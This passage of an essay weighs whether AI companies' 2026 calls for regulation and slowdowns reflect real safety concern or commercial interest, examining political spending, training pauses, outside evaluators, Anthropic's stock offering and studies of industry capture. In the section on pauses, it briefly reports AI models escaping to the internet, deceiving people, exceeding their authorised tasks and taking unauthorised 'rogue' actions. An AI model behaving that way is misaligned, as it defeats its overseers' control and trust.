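The divisions over state law carried over into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that must disclose its donors and may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Most of the money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Other backers included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. The fund wants a single national policy instead of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

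Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, started Public First Action to back candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. The group does not have to name its donors, and the gift is public because Anthropic announced it.

Meta set up its own funds and had put about $65 million into them by February, though *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) wrongly lists Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the founders of the Andreessen and Brockman fund. All these sums date from early in the campaign and understate what the groups had by November.

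Brockman's donations complicate both sides of the argument about motive. He signed OpenAI's November appeal for limits on superintelligence after paying for a campaign against a legislator who had written a fairly mild safety law. OpenAI said the donations were personal and that the company had not given to the fund. Whether he was acting for himself or for OpenAI, he was spending alongside the investors who own the start-ups, so he was not paying for rules that start-ups could not afford.

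Anthropic's $20 million gift shows that the company wants regulation, but a company that wanted a barrier to entry could have made the same gift. It was also cheap for Anthropic, at less than four hours' revenue at the company's mid-2026 rate of about $47 billion a year.

### Pauses, delays and cancelled releases

A sacrifice is not good evidence of fear if a company without that fear would have made it too. Most of the pauses in 2026 followed an accident, and a company that has just lost control of its product has ordinary commercial reasons to stop and fix it.

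OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the pause in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), where it also said that training now runs without live internet access and that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Losing eleven days of work is expensive for a company of that size. But another escape so soon after the attack on Hugging Face could have brought lawsuits and perhaps a ban, so even a chief executive who cared only about the company's interests might have ordered the pause.

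Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because OpenAI had planned to sell the model in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A model like that is also a poor product, since few businesses want an agent that lies about its work. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks.

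Anthropic paused some work during the summer too, after its own agents had taken unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that it was the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause. Axios reports that for several weeks it stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on unreleased models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to other work and held back new features.

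The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is better evidence because no accident forced it. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

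Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic lost through the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. In the comments, one reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and would have used its chips for later stages anyway. Another replies that an employee would be tempted to expose a false claim this public. Both points are reasonable. The evaluators inside Anthropic could settle the question by comparing the training schedule before and after the decision.

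Even a real delay might pay for itself. If the next model would add $10 billion a year to Anthropic's profit, a six-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion. Anthropic's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so a rise of less than 0.1 per cent would make up for that. The delay could be a good investment if it made customers or regulators trust the company slightly more. However, Amodei announced it eleven days after trading began, so it is unlikely to have been a way to sell the shares.

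In 2023 Anthropic promised to make a much larger sacrifice. It said it would stop training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready for them, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Futurism, the company reasoned that with no law to bind its competitors, a developer that paused alone would fall behind while less careful ones went on. This is the assurance game again, and the argument is sound. But Anthropic gave up its most demanding commitment seven months before it asked governments to impose limits on everyone. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not, and that in some cases outside pressure left it little choice.

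### What the evaluators may publish

Admitting outside evaluators costs a company little money but can embarrass it. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October. "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement, set out in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

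Some redaction is unavoidable, because a full report on how a model's safeguards fail could help somebody get around them. But the company decides what counts as confidential, and readers can't see what it removed. In its review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, published on 20 October, METR agreed that the current risk of catastrophe was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also said that examples missing from the public version had made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though the public could not check those examples. This criticism came a month before Anthropic sold shares, which suggests that the company did not want evaluators only for show.

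The evaluators are there by invitation, and no law stops either company from ending the arrangement after a bad report. That is a good reason to support Amodei's request to make it compulsory. The request is also one of the better signs of sincerity, since Anthropic could have taken credit for a voluntary scheme and remained free to cancel it.

### The stock offering and the cost of the race

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares throughout the months when it asked for a slowdown. According to The Next Web, it filed confidentially for a stock offering on 1 June 2026 and published its paper on a coordinated slowdown within days. On 9 June, The Next Web reports, it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark. It went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO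 ever" (November 2026). It also released new versions of its Claude models that month.

The releases are consistent with what Amodei asked for, because he has never proposed stopping. But shareholders who paid that much expect fast growth and will make the next delay harder. That pressure may already explain why Anthropic chose a shorter waiting period for itself than the one Amodei proposed for the law.

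Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be the companies' finances rather than safety. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, likewise notes that a slower race would cut training costs while the companies kept earning money from their existing models.

The short life of each model makes this more plausible. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear, so a company has little time to earn back its costs. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and then earns $1 billion a month above its running costs. If a better model replaces it after 8 months, the company makes a profit of $2 billion. If the replacement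 comes after 12 months, the profit triples to $6 billion.

In this example, the company gains only if its rivals slow down too. If they don't, its customers leave after 8 months whether or not it has a replacement ready. The saving can therefore explain why a company would ask for a joint slowdown, but it is a poor explanation for Anthropic delaying on its own.

Much of the spending is also hard to cut. *AI Is Slowing Down*, a critic's newsletter from June 2026, adds up Anthropic's commitments for chips and computing: $330 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, $30 billion with CoreWeave and $15 billion with SpaceX. Training fewer models would not cancel those contracts. The newsletter calculates that Anthropic must reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for them. That requires growth of about 55 per cent a year for three years, from $47 billion in mid-2026.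 A slowdown would make this harder if customers pay mainly for better models, but easier if Anthropic has more customers than it can serve, because chips not used for training could run existing models. Amodei said that pacing does not mean cutting investment, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

If money were the main motive, the company in the worst financial position should push hardest for a slowdown. The same newsletter says OpenAI expects to spend at least $852 billion more than it earns by the end of 2030. Ifeng reports that Anthropic told investors in September that it would make a profit that quarter. Yet Anthropic asked for a slowdown first and proposed the more detailed law, while OpenAI followed with a looser plan. This counts against Wimbish and Dayen's explanation, though not decisively. One profitable quarter is far from enough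 to pay for $375 billion of commitments, and the newsletter estimated that Anthropic would need at least another $200 billion within a year. The stock offering raised about two fifths of that.

Share prices offer another test, one that economists have also applied to the railway laws. On the first Monday after Amodei's September essay, SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 13 per cent, and the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell more than 4 per cent. The fall in chip shares fits the idea that a slowdown would cut spending. But if investors had expected the savings to make OpenAI more valuable, SoftBank should have risen. One day's prices are weak evidence, and Altman had said that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026, which may have disappointed SoftBank's shareholders more than the essay did. Hornstein found in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*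 that the pledges had also unsettled some start-ups that build on the two companies' models.

Altman gave safety as the reason for postponing OpenAI's offering, an apparently large sacrifice. But iNews24 notes that the *New York Times* had reported in June, before the calls for a slowdown intensified, that OpenAI was considering a delay because of its valuation. A company that expects a poor price has a strong financial reason to wait, and safety is a more flattering explanation.

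According to ifeng, Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said in September that he would believe in the slowdown if Anthropic postponed its stock offering or announced six months without pre-training. Anthropic went ahead with the offering and delayed pre-training for about a quarter of that time, so it failed his test. But the test is severe. A company only a few months ahead would lose its whole lead by pausing alone for six months, and Amodei has always argued that no company can accept that loss.

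### Two studies of the industry's influence

Researchers have also tried to study the industry's lobbying systematically. For their 2024 paper, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February of that year with policy experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In interviews lasting 40 to 60 minutes, they showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI.

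The experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews. This means steering which problems and solutions politicians discuss, for example by telling them that regulation would let China win. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information about the models in 9. Seven mentioned politicians' deference to technical experts and famous executives, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

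Most of the experts feared that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to entry did not matter when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other thought AI companies were not yet trying to protect their markets because their products were not yet profitable. That second reason no longer holds, so new interviews might well get a different answer. Most of the experts also thought that US policy had not been captured at that point.

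Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, including lobbying, breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Team members had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 came from a search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the EU AI Act negotiations, between October 2023 and March 2025. They counted 249 instances. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the most common category was evasion of the law, which covers both ignoring laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, and interpreting them in contentious ways. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

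The counts depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appears in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers had collected but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Two people read each article separately, and they often disagreed. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which does not show that another team would reach the same list. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

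Both studies suggest that the industry mostly pushed against regulation from 2023 to early 2025. That fits the positions OpenAI, Google and Meta took on the California bills, and it is closer to corrosive capture than to the use of rules against small competitors. But neither study can show why any company acted as it did. Wei's experts were outside observers, and the reasons they gave him for why companies sometimes support regulation ranged from real concern for public safety to forcing costs on competitors. Birhane's team coded news reports, and an executive could make the same public statement out of fear or calculation. One of their categories, "ethics washing", covers companies that pose as guardians of safety without taking meaningful action. Whether Amodei's essays belong in that category depends on whether Anthropic's actions were meaningful, which is the point in dispute. Neither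 study applies Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires showing that a policy moved away from the public interest because the industry meant it to.

Historians learned from railway presidents' letters to one another that the presidents disagreed. The equivalent evidence for AI would be executives' messages about whom a threshold would cover or what a six-week delay would cost. The subscribers' lawsuit could reveal some of those messages if it gets far enough for a judge to order the companies to hand them over.
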